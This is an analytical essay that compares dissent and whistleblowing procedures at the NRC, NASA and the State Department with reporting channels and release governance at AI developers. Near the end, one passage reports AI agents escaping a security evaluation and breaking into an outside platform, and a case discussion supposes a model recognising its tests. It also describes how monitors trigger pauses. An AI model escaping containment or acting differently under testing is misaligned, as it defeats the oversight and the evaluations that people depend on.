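The panel advises, but the head of the office that issued the disputed document, or a deputy, normally decides and has to explain the decision in writing, so officials may judge their own office's work. The 2023 target for this step was 30 business days, which brought the total to 135, or about six months. Contractors cannot appeal, but an employee then had 15 business days to do so, usually to the executive director for operations, the NRC's most senior staff official. The target for the appeal was 77 business days, and there is no further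 appeal within the programme.

The directive does not suspend the disputed decision in the meantime, although the programme's manager must alert senior officials to a DPO that appears to raise an immediate danger. The NRC keeps the file of a completed case for 30 years. The filer can ask the agency to publish it, but managers decide whether to publish it and what to remove.

### Michael Peck and the Diablo Canyon plant

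Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E). In 2011 the company sent the NRC a new study of the local geology. According to Peck's *Differing Professional Opinion*, the study concluded that three nearby faults could shake the ground much harder than the earthquake PG&E had assumed when showing that the plant could shut down safely. *Diablo Canyon*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that supported his case, recounts that he filed a non-concurrence and later a differing professional opinion (DPO).

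The dispute was about which earthquake analysis applied. Peck considered the Double Design Earthquake analysis binding. It assumed a peak ground acceleration of 0.4 g, or 40% of the acceleration due to gravity. A separate analysis of the larger Hosgri fault assumed 0.75 g. The NRC's staff thought the Hosgri analysis covered the newly assessed faults because the plant had passed a test with much stronger shaking.

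In *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer*, Peck (2015) replied that the two figures were not comparable, because the Hosgri analysis used less cautious methods. For the mechanisms that drive the reactor's control rods, the 0.4 g analysis predicted about twice as much stress as the 0.75 g one. A plant could therefore pass the Hosgri test and still fail the one in its licence. He argued that PG&E needed a licence amendment and that the NRC's rules did not support running the reactors without it. The amendment process would have given the public notice and a chance to ask for a hearing.

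According to Pedersen's *Differing Professional Opinion Involving Diablo Canyon Seismic Issues*, a memo by the programme's manager, the NRC received Peck's differing professional opinion (DPO) on 19 July 2013 and accepted it on 31 July. The newspaper New Times reported that the review panel ruled against him. Peck had asked the agency to make his DPO public, but few people outside the agency knew of it until the Associated Press reported it in August 2014. The executive director for operations, Mark Satorius, rejected Peck's appeal on 9 September 2014, almost 14 months after Peck filed the DPO, and the reactors kept running throughout that time. The next morning, staff were asked by email to publish the case file urgently (NRC, 2014).

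Peck thought the agency had been "more focused on justifying past decisions" than on the issues he raised, and complained that it had excused inaction by saying there was no immediate danger. But he noted no immediate or significant safety issue in his own DPO, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains*. He argued in it that running a plant outside its licence limits erodes the safety margin. The case is therefore poor evidence that the NRC ignored an imminent hazard.

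Peck's case is better evidence of what the procedure can and cannot do. He believed he had something like case A, a clear breach of a written rule, but the agency read the rule differently. He got a panel, an appeal and eventually publication, far more than Boisjoly got at Thiokol. However, the last person to rule on his objection was in charge of the staff whose position he disputed.

### How often staff use the procedures, and what follows

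Mike King, the NRC's current executive director, told Nuclear News that staff use the two procedures about 10 times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions (*NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). This could mean that staff settle most disagreements informally, or that they are afraid to file. In an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (2018), Harrison warned that the number of filings doesn't measure how well the procedures work, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

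It is even harder to establish how often these procedures change a decision. Harrison found that the NRC's tracking data confirmed complaints about delay but could not be used to test the other complaints. Some successes are also invisible to outsiders. If a manager revises a draft and the objector then signs it, the finished document does not show the objection, although the agency keeps the form.

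Reviewers sometimes agree with a dissenter. A DPO about the Columbia Generating Station, a reactor in Washington State, challenged how inspectors had closed a case about an illegal shipment of radioactive waste. In NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018), the panel upheld at least one of the filer's points. It could not understand why inspectors had accepted the owner's review of how far the problem extended. But a panel's agreement doesn't oblige the office head to change anything.

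An objection can also reach the top of the agency and be rejected. In a paper on changes to reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners about a non-concurrence over the criteria for treating an inspection finding as more than minor. The commissioners approved the changes in March 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

The NRC can answer a DPO too late to affect the decision it disputes. At the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with only one. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62, and staff filed DPOs against the extensions (Lochbaum 2017, *NRC's Decision Making*). With a target of 135 business days for answering a DPO, the agency could answer on time but months after the extensions had run out.

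Evidence on fear of reprisal is limited. The rules forbid reprisal by managers or colleagues and allow the agency to discipline those responsible. Harrison nevertheless found that some employees were reluctant to file because they feared negative consequences or did not trust the procedure to reach the right decision. In interviews, a main reason for the procedures' bad reputation was the belief that they were ineffective. This suggests that banning reprisal isn't enough to get staff to speak up, because they may still think speaking up is pointless.

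Harrison collected more than 400 concerns from surveys, interviews and written comments. People who had filed objections mostly worried about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who ruled on those objections mostly worried about the time and effort involved. Some interviewees had volunteered, so the collection can't show how common either view was or how often reprisals occurred.

Uncertainty about the rules may also have deterred people. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that management decide what it expected from the process, explain this clearly to staff, and write more detailed guidance.

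### Much shorter deadlines since March 2026

The NRC revised both procedures on 6 March 2026. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress had told it to keep a differing opinion's effect on schedules proportionate to the opinion's safety significance, and a 2025 executive order required wider reform of the agency. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also called for faster handling of DPOs and ways to settle them without escalation.

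According to Nuclear News, the NRC used to take 59 business days to process a non-concurrence and now aims for 11 to 15. Its target for a differing professional opinion (DPO) fell from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. A new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance to safety, and the agency gives more resources to those that rank higher. Staff also check whether the agency has already answered the same objection. The people assigned to a case now work on nothing else until they finish it. The agency tried the new process on two non-concurrences, which took 7.5 business days on average.

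King said the changes would not make reviews less thorough: "We don't want to spend years resolving an issue if it's not that important." Faster reviews also help dissenters, as Palo Verde shows. But a complicated DPO must now go from filing to decision in less than a third of the time the panel alone used to have for its report, and the two trials involved only non-concurrences. The revision also addresses cost, the managers' main complaint in 2018, more directly than it addresses the dissenters' doubts about the quality of the reviews.

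The screening tool has a weakness when people disagree about how important an issue is. If an official wrongly ranks an objection as minor at the start, the reviewers will have less time and fewer people to discover the mistake.

The records can also help people who oversee the agency. In September 2026, Patty Murray and Marcy Kaptur, two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, asked the NRC for every non-concurrence and DPO about its reforms under the executive order, with management's responses. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), gave the agency 15 days to respond. Legislators who could not judge 27 sets of new rules unaided can use the records to see where the agency's own experts objected.

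### NASA's technical authorities and formal dissent

After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the accident board concluded that NASA's engineers and safety staff depended too heavily on the programme they were supposed to check. The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. The authority would be funded directly by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

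NASA now divides responsibility for its projects between project managers, who control the budget and schedule, and technical authorities, who are specialists in engineering, safety or crew health and oversee technical standards. A project's chief engineer may work with the project team every day but reports to NASA's chief engineer through a separate engineering organisation, and the project does not fund the position. The project manager needs the technical authority's formal agreement to accept a risk to safety or to the mission's success.

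Under NASA's rules for space-flight projects, team members can agree with a management decision, disagree but support it, or file a formal dissent. For a formal dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on, their differing positions and reasons, and their recommendations. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. The dissenter can keep appealing, up to NASA's administrator. If time is short, both sides can argue their case in person and complete the paperwork afterwards.

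Notifying a second level of management makes it harder for one layer of managers to withhold an objection, as happened before the Challenger launch. The joint document gives senior officials the objection in a form the dissenter has approved.

The system had a hard test in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia. On the first flight, in 2005, a large piece of foam had again broken off the fuel tank. NASA removed the part it came from but did not change the foam over the brackets that held pipes to the tank. At the final readiness review, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both declared themselves "no-go" because this foam might also come off.

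The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their case and overruled them. He argued that the danger was mainly to the shuttle, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if inspections in orbit found serious damage. He also thought a delay would put more pressure on later flights. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not fight the decision further, because they agreed that the crew could take refuge on the station. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

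The person responsible for the decision heard the objection directly from those who held it and had to give reasons for rejecting it. The objectors also made clear which danger they could accept and which they couldn't. But they were two of the most senior technical officials at NASA, so their case is weak evidence of whether a junior engineer would dare to use the same system. The safe return also doesn't settle who was right about the foam.

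According to Harrison's comparison of the two agencies, NASA also offers an anonymous route and an ombudsman, who helps staff resolve disputes informally. Like the NRC, NASA relied on survey questions to find out whether its system worked.

### Who judges, who pays, and what happens meanwhile

| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC Differing Professional Opinion | NASA formal dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who judges** | Usually the senior manager above the document's signer | Usually the head of the office responsible, advised by a panel; then the executive director | The next manager up, then higher levels as far as the administrator |
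| **Who pays the judge** | The NRC | The NRC, including the panel members | NASA; only the technical authorities have funding separate from the project |
| **Whether work stops** | The document normally waits | No automatic stop | NASA tries to settle the dispute first, but the project manager can go ahead at risk after telling higher levels |
| **What record remains** | The form, kept with the document | A case file, kept for 30 years | The joint statement and the decision, kept in the project's records |

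Both the NRC and NASA rule on objections internally. They differ mainly in when independent staff become involved. NASA assigns people with their own funding and managers to a project from the start, so they can ask for tests and question assumptions long before a dispute. At the NRC, independent reviewers normally become involved only after someone has filed a differing professional opinion (DPO), when the agency may already have defended the decision in public.

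The NRC's process offers more to junior staff, because an inspector can obtain a panel of experts and a reasoned ruling without first persuading a chief engineer to support their concern. NASA's approach is better at supplying evidence early, which both groups of shuttle engineers lacked, but it depends on technical authorities staying independent of colleagues they work with every day.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

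The US State Department gives its staff a weaker right to dissent. Its Dissent Channel, created in 1971 during the Vietnam War, lets them send disagreements about foreign policy to the department's leaders. The Policy Planning Staff manages the channel and should provide a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid retaliation, but no panel examines the argument, nobody has to rule on it, and there is no appeal.

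In 2016, 51 officials used the channel to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, but the policy did not change. In January 2017, about 1,000 officials signed a dissent against President Trump's restrictions on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

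## How reporting channels inside AI companies work

An employee with a safety concern at an AI developer usually has to rely on the company's reporting policy, which explains whom to tell, who will investigate and how the company will protect them. Companies mostly write these policies for cases like fraud or harassment, where an investigator can find out what happened and compare it with a rule, so the policies fit disagreements about risk less easily.

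OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024, after criticism of its non-disparagement agreements. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies, began a campaign in July 2025 to get the other developers to do the same. Anthropic published its own that December.

### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its scaling policy

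Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct comes under separate policies, which Anthropic had not published when AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reviewed the first version of the whistleblowing policy. The policy is for employees and directors, though AIWI thought research partners and outside evaluators could probably use the channel too.

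Anthropic gave its staff a revised reporting policy in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. An employee who isn't sure whether something is a breach can ask about it informally, and Anthropic does not count that conversation as a report. To make a formal report, the employee sends an email or uses an anonymous hotline run on an outside company's software. People who report anonymously get a password so they can log in later to add documents or answer questions.

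By default, the Responsible Scaling Officer investigates reports. A report about the officer goes to an alternative recipient, who was Anthropic's president in the December 2025 version. The board gets a quarterly update and should hear promptly if an investigation substantiates a material risk.

Since December, Anthropic has added the informal step and new ways to report, and has aligned the text with its rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. The alignment may be the most important change, because the looser scaling policy may leave employees with fewer rules to cite when they report a breach.

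The officer who investigates reports also helps decide whether each risk assessment is adequate, which is a weakness in this arrangement. An employee who thinks an assessment broke the policy may therefore be complaining about the investigator's own decision, and it isn't clear whether such a complaint counts as a report "about" the officer. The board also gets prompt notice only if someone first finds the report substantiated.

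Staff who report a concern have few guarantees about how it will be handled. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which scores developers' policies, gave Anthropic no points for acknowledging reports within a week, giving feedback within three months or allowing an appeal.

Anthropic's transparency page, updated in July, lists two other channels for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum where employees can suggest safety improvements (Anthropic, 2026). An employee could raise almost any worry in the forum, but Anthropic doesn't promise on the page to investigate or answer it.

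### OpenAI's separate tracks for misconduct and safety

The *Raising Concerns Policy* that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. It divides reports into misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns". Misconduct includes breaches of law or company policy and health or safety risks in the workplace. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

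At OpenAI, people can report misconduct to a manager, the Compliance team, human resources, the legal department or the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the report to an investigating team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigators collect documents, interview those involved and decide whether anyone broke a rule. They then discuss the findings with human resources and agree on the outcome with the appropriate manager.

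The reporter should get an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including retaliation, the company may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. Under the policy, the company decides whether to tell the board's Audit Committee about serious allegations.

OpenAI handles safety concerns differently. It prefers staff to raise them in ordinary technical discussions, because judging them often takes a lot of context. If that fails or feels uncomfortable, staff can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults subject-matter experts and checks whether the right people made the decision, or are making it, with enough information. It can conclude that they did, or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

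OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". The safety section doesn't include the deadlines that apply to misconduct reports, and OpenAI promises there only that Compliance will tell the reporter when the review has ended. Unlike an NRC panel, which examines whether a dissenter's technical argument is right, OpenAI's Compliance team checks only whether the argument reached the right people.

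A compliance team can reasonably check whether an objection reached the people making a decision, though it would be badly placed to overrule researchers on a technical question. Such a check would have helped before the Challenger launch, when the engineers' objection never reached the people who decided. But decision-makers can pass the check by hearing an objection and dismissing it without explaining why.

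### Reports to outsiders and trade secrets

Under OpenAI's policy, staff can report a concern to an outside authority without telling the company first. The policy lists regulators, law enforcement and Congress, and mentions the California attorney general's hotline for potentially catastrophic safety issues.

When it announced the policy, OpenAI (2026) distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in protected disclosures, and the company cites national security as a reason. The policy's examples of misconduct include leaking to the media and taking documents outside the company's systems, unless the law protects the person who does so.

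Under the policy, an engineer could therefore take a concern to the attorney general, but giving the same test results to a newspaper would be misconduct. (An appendix on the European Union describes limited circumstances in which the law may protect public disclosure.) The list of outside authorities omits independent safety evaluators, which became important when OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026.

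### What OpenAI changed in January 2026

OpenAI's reporting policy has grown from three pages in 2024 to 13. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written before the revision, criticised the company for running its channels through the legal team, which would also have to defend it in any dispute that followed. Compliance now coordinates the process, although the legal department can still receive reports.

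According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the revised policy at least partly addressed eight of the group's 13 recommendations. AIWI also called it the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. The group had shared its criticisms with OpenAI's leaders beforehand, but they replied that a revision was already under way, so it's hard to know how much the campaign achieved.

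AIWI still found no right of appeal and no sign that OpenAI measures how well the system works. It was also unclear how independent Compliance is from executives, or whether an employee could enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate where no statute applies. California's law on frontier AI requires monthly updates to people who use certain internal channels, but OpenAI's policy doesn't promise these updates.

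OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The 2026 version drops that sentence and says instead that the company can't access the metadata that would identify the person. That covers the hotline's software, but a manager could still try to guess the author from the details of a report, which the 2024 rule prohibited.

OpenAI does not seem to have revised the policy since. Diario TI's *OpenAI despide a tres empleados y alega manejo indebido de información sensible* (2026) still cited the January version when it covered the October dismissals.

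### The three test cases under each policy

Anthropic's channel is meant for problems like the skipped test in **Case A**. The engineer could ask informally whether the test was required and then file a report, which the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally investigate.

At OpenAI, the same complaint could be handled as a safety concern or as misconduct. The policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but lists intentional violations of safety policies as misconduct. Managers in case A knew they were skipping the test, so the engineer should say so in the report. A misconduct report should lead to fact-finding and a judgement on whether someone broke a rule. If Compliance treats the complaint as a safety concern, it could close the matter after finding that the right managers had made an informed decision to skip the test.

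OpenAI's policy also doesn't delay a release while Compliance looks into a report, so a 30-day update may come after the model is public. A disputed NRC document, by contrast, normally has to wait.

**Case B**, the false statement to a regulator, fits OpenAI's misconduct track if the statement broke a law or company policy, as it probably did. The employee could also tell the regulator directly. Anthropic's policy may cover the report if the monitoring in question is part of the company's scaling commitments. Otherwise, the report belongs under one of the company's other policies.

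The Future of Life Institute gives Anthropic 10 out of 10 and OpenAI 2 for protecting staff who report that the company deliberately deceived regulators, evaluators or the public, or disclosed too little about its risks. The gap probably reflects how explicitly each company addresses the subject, since OpenAI's general ban on breaking the law would cover many such deceptions.

The policies differ most clearly on **Case C**, the disagreement about risk. Anthropic's noncompliance channel doesn't cover it, so the researcher would have to use the general forum, or comment on the draft risk report if the company asked for feedback. OpenAI's reporting policy covers it because it requires only a good-faith concern about harm, and its examples include gaps in testing and emerging risks from new capabilities.

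Even so, the researcher would probably get little from OpenAI's review by arguing only that the chief executive misjudged the risk. Under the policy, staff who disagree with a decision should consider whether it was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". A stronger argument would be that the decision-makers lacked information. If nobody told them that the model may have recognised the tests, they didn't know how little the good results might mean, and Compliance has a reason to escalate the concern. If they knew and released the model anyway, the review has probably done all it can.

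### Complaints about senior management

Reporting a concern about the chief executive is difficult at both companies. Anthropic's alternative recipient helps only when a report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer. A report about the chief executive would go by default to that officer, who makes the main risk decisions jointly with the chief executive. In the December version, the alternative recipient was the president, who is the chief executive's sister. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic no points for a separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors.

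It gave OpenAI full marks on the same item, which seems inconsistent with the policy. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a misconduct report, and Compliance can involve a board committee, but the policy doesn't explain how an employee can reach a committee directly. AIWI reviewed the same policy and found no separate process for reports about senior leaders. The institute also used companies' survey answers, which may explain the difference. An OpenAI employee with a complaint about the chief executive would have to trust Compliance to take it to the board. It is also unclear which manager would agree on the outcome.

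### How the other developers compare

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine developers in July 2026. It scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features, taken mostly from international standards, with some additions specific to AI. These are its scores for the four highest-ranked companies:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
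|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection against retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Governance and quality checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| **Overall** | **5.7** | **5.4** | **5.6** | **4.7** |

The small differences among the top scores are not very reliable. OpenAI scored zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy says the Integrity Line provides it. If the institute corrected that score and removed the doubtful full marks for a channel for concerns about executives, the two changes would cancel out. A zero can also mean only that the institute found no information.

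**Google DeepMind** has no public whistleblowing policy of its own, but Google's code of conduct describes ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) bases the company's score largely on what the company told the institute. When the institute asked whether Google's policy was public, Google said it was, citing the code and several internal policies that outsiders can't check. A Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems, which AIWI cites, placed Google among the bottom three, so its standing depends a lot on what evaluators look at and whom they compare it with.

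**Meta** has a whistleblower policy that the public can't read, and is developing a separate procedure for reports about AI risk. Those reports would all reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, as well as an internal governance group. Unless Meta makes exceptions, a report about either official would go to that official.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 1.0. It has no public policy, though it has said that its employees are free to warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety.

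**Microsoft** isn't among the nine companies in the index, but the institute names it, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as unusually open about its whistleblowing system, including by publishing annual statistics. This is useful information about the parent company, but it doesn't show how its AI staff fare.

These scores are mostly based on documents. The index covers what happened to people who spoke up in a separate section, and its findings there don't always match the scores. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the institute concluded that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. OpenAI dismissed an executive in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination, after she had opposed a planned feature for erotic content. The index reports both events but doesn't establish that her opposition led to her dismissal. An AI engineer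 at Google claims unfair dismissal after protesting against the company's military work, and Google disputes the claim. A tribunal judge rejected another Google employee's claim of retaliation for whistleblowing.

This section is also a poor guide to how often retaliation happens, because the institute can only list disputes that became public. The institute stopped collecting evidence in early June, before OpenAI's dismissals that October.

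### What staff know about the channels, and whether they trust them

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI developers for its campaign page, *AI Companies*. It reports that a large share did not know about their company's whistleblowing system or didn't understand it. Some suspected that a report would be useless, or even a trap. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" from using an official channel. A former insider claimed that managers automatically found out when someone took a training course on internal whistleblowing.

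AIWI doesn't give the number of interviews or break the results down by company, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk to a whistleblowing charity. The interviews show that some insiders distrust the channels, but not how common that distrust is or whether it is justified. The NRC heard something similar from its own staff in 2018.

An anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University may provide better figures. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can answer questions about what concerns they might raise, what stops them and how their employers evaluate concerns. They don't have to name their employer, which should make it safer to answer honestly. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to rank the companies.

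### Whether internal reporting prevents harm

The largest body of evidence comes from other industries. Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. They found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits afterward.

The result suggests that a busy hotline often means employees trust it and managers learn of trouble early enough to fix it. A developer that presents a lack of safety reports as a good sign may just have a channel that nobody uses.

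But the study is observational. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, in which case a new hotline alone wouldn't reduce a badly run company's fines. Fines and lawsuits also usually follow conduct that a court or regulator can recognise as wrong, such as fraud or discrimination, so the result is most relevant to cases A and B. It provides very little evidence about whether a hotline would help a company judge the risk in case C, or prevent a rare disaster that no company in the data had experienced. We also can't infer from a lower legal bill how companies treated the people who reported.

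AIWI also cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, which sells compliance software. Among companies that had lost money through misconduct, a third said their whistleblowing channels had uncovered more than 80% of the damage. The companies could count only the damage they knew about, so undetected misconduct would not have lowered that share.

### Reporting internally before going to a regulator

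Figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, show that in 2021 about three-quarters of the people who had received its whistleblower awards had first raised the matter inside their company. According to AIWI, 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented involved people who had reported internally first. The National Whistleblower Center, a legal advocacy group, therefore advises insiders to be very cautious about internal channels, especially if company lawyers handle the reports.

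The two figures describe different groups. The 75% covers people who received an award, while the 95% covers people who suffered retaliation, whether or not their information led anywhere. The figures therefore don't show that people who went to their employer first were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the SEC. That would follow only if 75% of all whistleblowers had gone to their employer first and accounted for 95% of the retaliation.

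Both figures also leave out everyone who told a manager, saw the problem fixed and never contacted the SEC, as well as people who gave up after their employer ignored them. An employer can retaliate only against someone it can identify, so a confidential tip to a regulator is safer than a conversation with one's boss. The figures are a good reason to get independent legal advice before making a serious internal report, as AIWI recommends. But they don't show how likely an AI researcher is to face retaliation, because nobody has counted how many people report internally without facing any.

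The companies could publish much of the missing information, such as how many reports they received, how many they upheld and how many of the people who made them still worked there a year later. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published some statistics on whistleblowing cases. AIWI found no major AI developer that did so. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy and to have people inside and outside the company review it. It once gave METR, an independent evaluator, some informal information about the channel's use, but it has not committed to publishing regular figures.

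## Giving objections a formal place in training and release decisions

A reporting channel does little for the researcher in case C, who thinks a model is too dangerous to release although nobody has broken a rule. That researcher needs standing in the release decision. A developer can grant different degrees of standing, from attaching a written objection to the risk report up to letting the objector block the release. Giving objectors more power makes sound objections more likely to succeed but also makes mistaken ones more damaging.

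### A written objection and a reasoned answer

The weakest power staff could have is to attach a written objection to the document that executives read before they decide. This keeps managers from filtering out the objection before it reaches executives, as they did before the Challenger launch. Anthropic already does something similar by sending internal feedback on a risk report to its decision-makers, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust.

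OpenAI may be moving the same way. Its September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training runs include an item called "Dissents (pre-mortems)", according to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain what went wrong. That makes it easier to voice a doubt, but executives may also treat a serious objection as part of the exercise. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal and is still working on a framework for them, so staff can't yet rely on the dissents item as a right.

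Attached objections can also become routine. If staff file them mainly to protect themselves in case something goes wrong, executives will learn to skip them. Developers can limit this by keeping objections short and requiring the author to name a result that would change their mind.

An objection is harder to ignore if decision-makers have to answer it than if it is only attached to the decision. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for a hypothetical AI project run by the US government. The channel would have to resolve concerns as well as receive them. A surrogate could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous, though in a small team the argument itself may still reveal who made it. The US nuclear regulator already gives its dissenters a decision with reasons, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't promise one.

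A named executive should answer an objection by a fixed date, because a committee can delay until the model is already public. The executive could still write only that the company considered the concern and found the risk acceptable. A useful answer would address the objector's main argument and describe the evidence that would have changed the decision. People could then compare that answer with what happened after release.

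### Reviewers outside the project and access to the board

Executives who want to release a model are poor judges of an objection to releasing it. At OpenAI, the obvious reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI now requires a model to pass one safety review before internal use and another before release, but states only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. It could require review with the group whenever a qualified employee files a written objection.

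The reviewers' independence would still depend on whom they work for. When the head of OpenAI's safety systems team left in July 2026, the company put the team under Mia Glaese, a vice president who also leads alignment, according to Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* notes that safety staff who work beside the researchers building the models can catch problems before the important choices have been made, while a separate team is freer to push back. NASA tries to get both advantages by placing safety specialists in projects but paying them from another budget.

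A company can also bring in outside reviewers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests that independent firms check whether a developer has followed its own framework. The paper notes that employees may tell an outside reviewer things they haven't told senior management, although they may also censor themselves. In the least demanding version, the company delays nothing, whatever the reviewer finds. In stronger versions, it holds back certain actions until it complies with key areas of the framework.

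These reviews would suit the skipped test in case A, but not the dispute in case C. Homewood and colleagues treat assessing whether a framework is good enough as a separate kind of review, which requires the reviewer to judge the risk as well as the paperwork.

Direct access to the board lets an employee go past the executives who rejected an objection. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require changes or halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had formally asked for a delay twice. He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information, and that nobody had resisted. We don't know whether an employee's objection prompted any of these requests.

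The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The committee could therefore have to ask managers to explain an objection they had rejected. As of September, Kolter was the only director of OpenAI's nonprofit who didn't also sit on the company's board.

Someone also has to pass the objection on. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, the US government's system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time it took critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any official could write a message, but according to a 1979 account, only the National Security Agency could send it to its final destination. A channel to an AI developer's board would have the same weakness if the legal or compliance team decided what to forward. The board would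 soon stop reading messages if staff wrote to it about everything, so it could ask them to get the executive's written answer first.

### Time, computing power and a short halt

The researcher in case C suspects that the model recognised its tests, and checking this requires more tests. Those take staff time and computing power, which the project's managers probably control. OpenAI's management chose to gather this kind of evidence during its August 2026 pause, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to entitle an individual objector to the resources needed to gather it. A company could set aside a small reserve of staff time and computing power and let the reviewer grant it to objectors.

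The company could also undermine this power by allowing too little testing. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 runs, there is a 74% chance that the behaviour won't appear in 300 runs. It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A small test that finds nothing could leave the objector worse off than no test, because managers would cite it as evidence of safety.

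More testing is of little use if the developer releases the model before the results are in. A short halt solves this by delaying the release decision for a fixed number of days. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting technical staff, as well as leaders, trigger emergency pauses.

OpenAI has a rule like this for its monitoring system. When the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue, the reverse of what Thiokol's engineers faced. However, the rule covers alerts from software, not arguments from employees. OpenAI can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's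 safety measures. The technical means of halting a run therefore exist, and the remaining decision is who may order it.

People may not stop an activity even when they have the chance. In summer 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a security evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, before the break-in, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later.

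### Vetoes

A veto is the strongest power, and companies tend to give it to senior people. When OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023, it gave its board a veto over decisions about developing and releasing models, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). The company's framework at the time also barred the release of any model whose remaining risk was above "medium". A fixed limit like this can block a release without anyone needing the courage to object, but it covers only dangers that the tests can measure.

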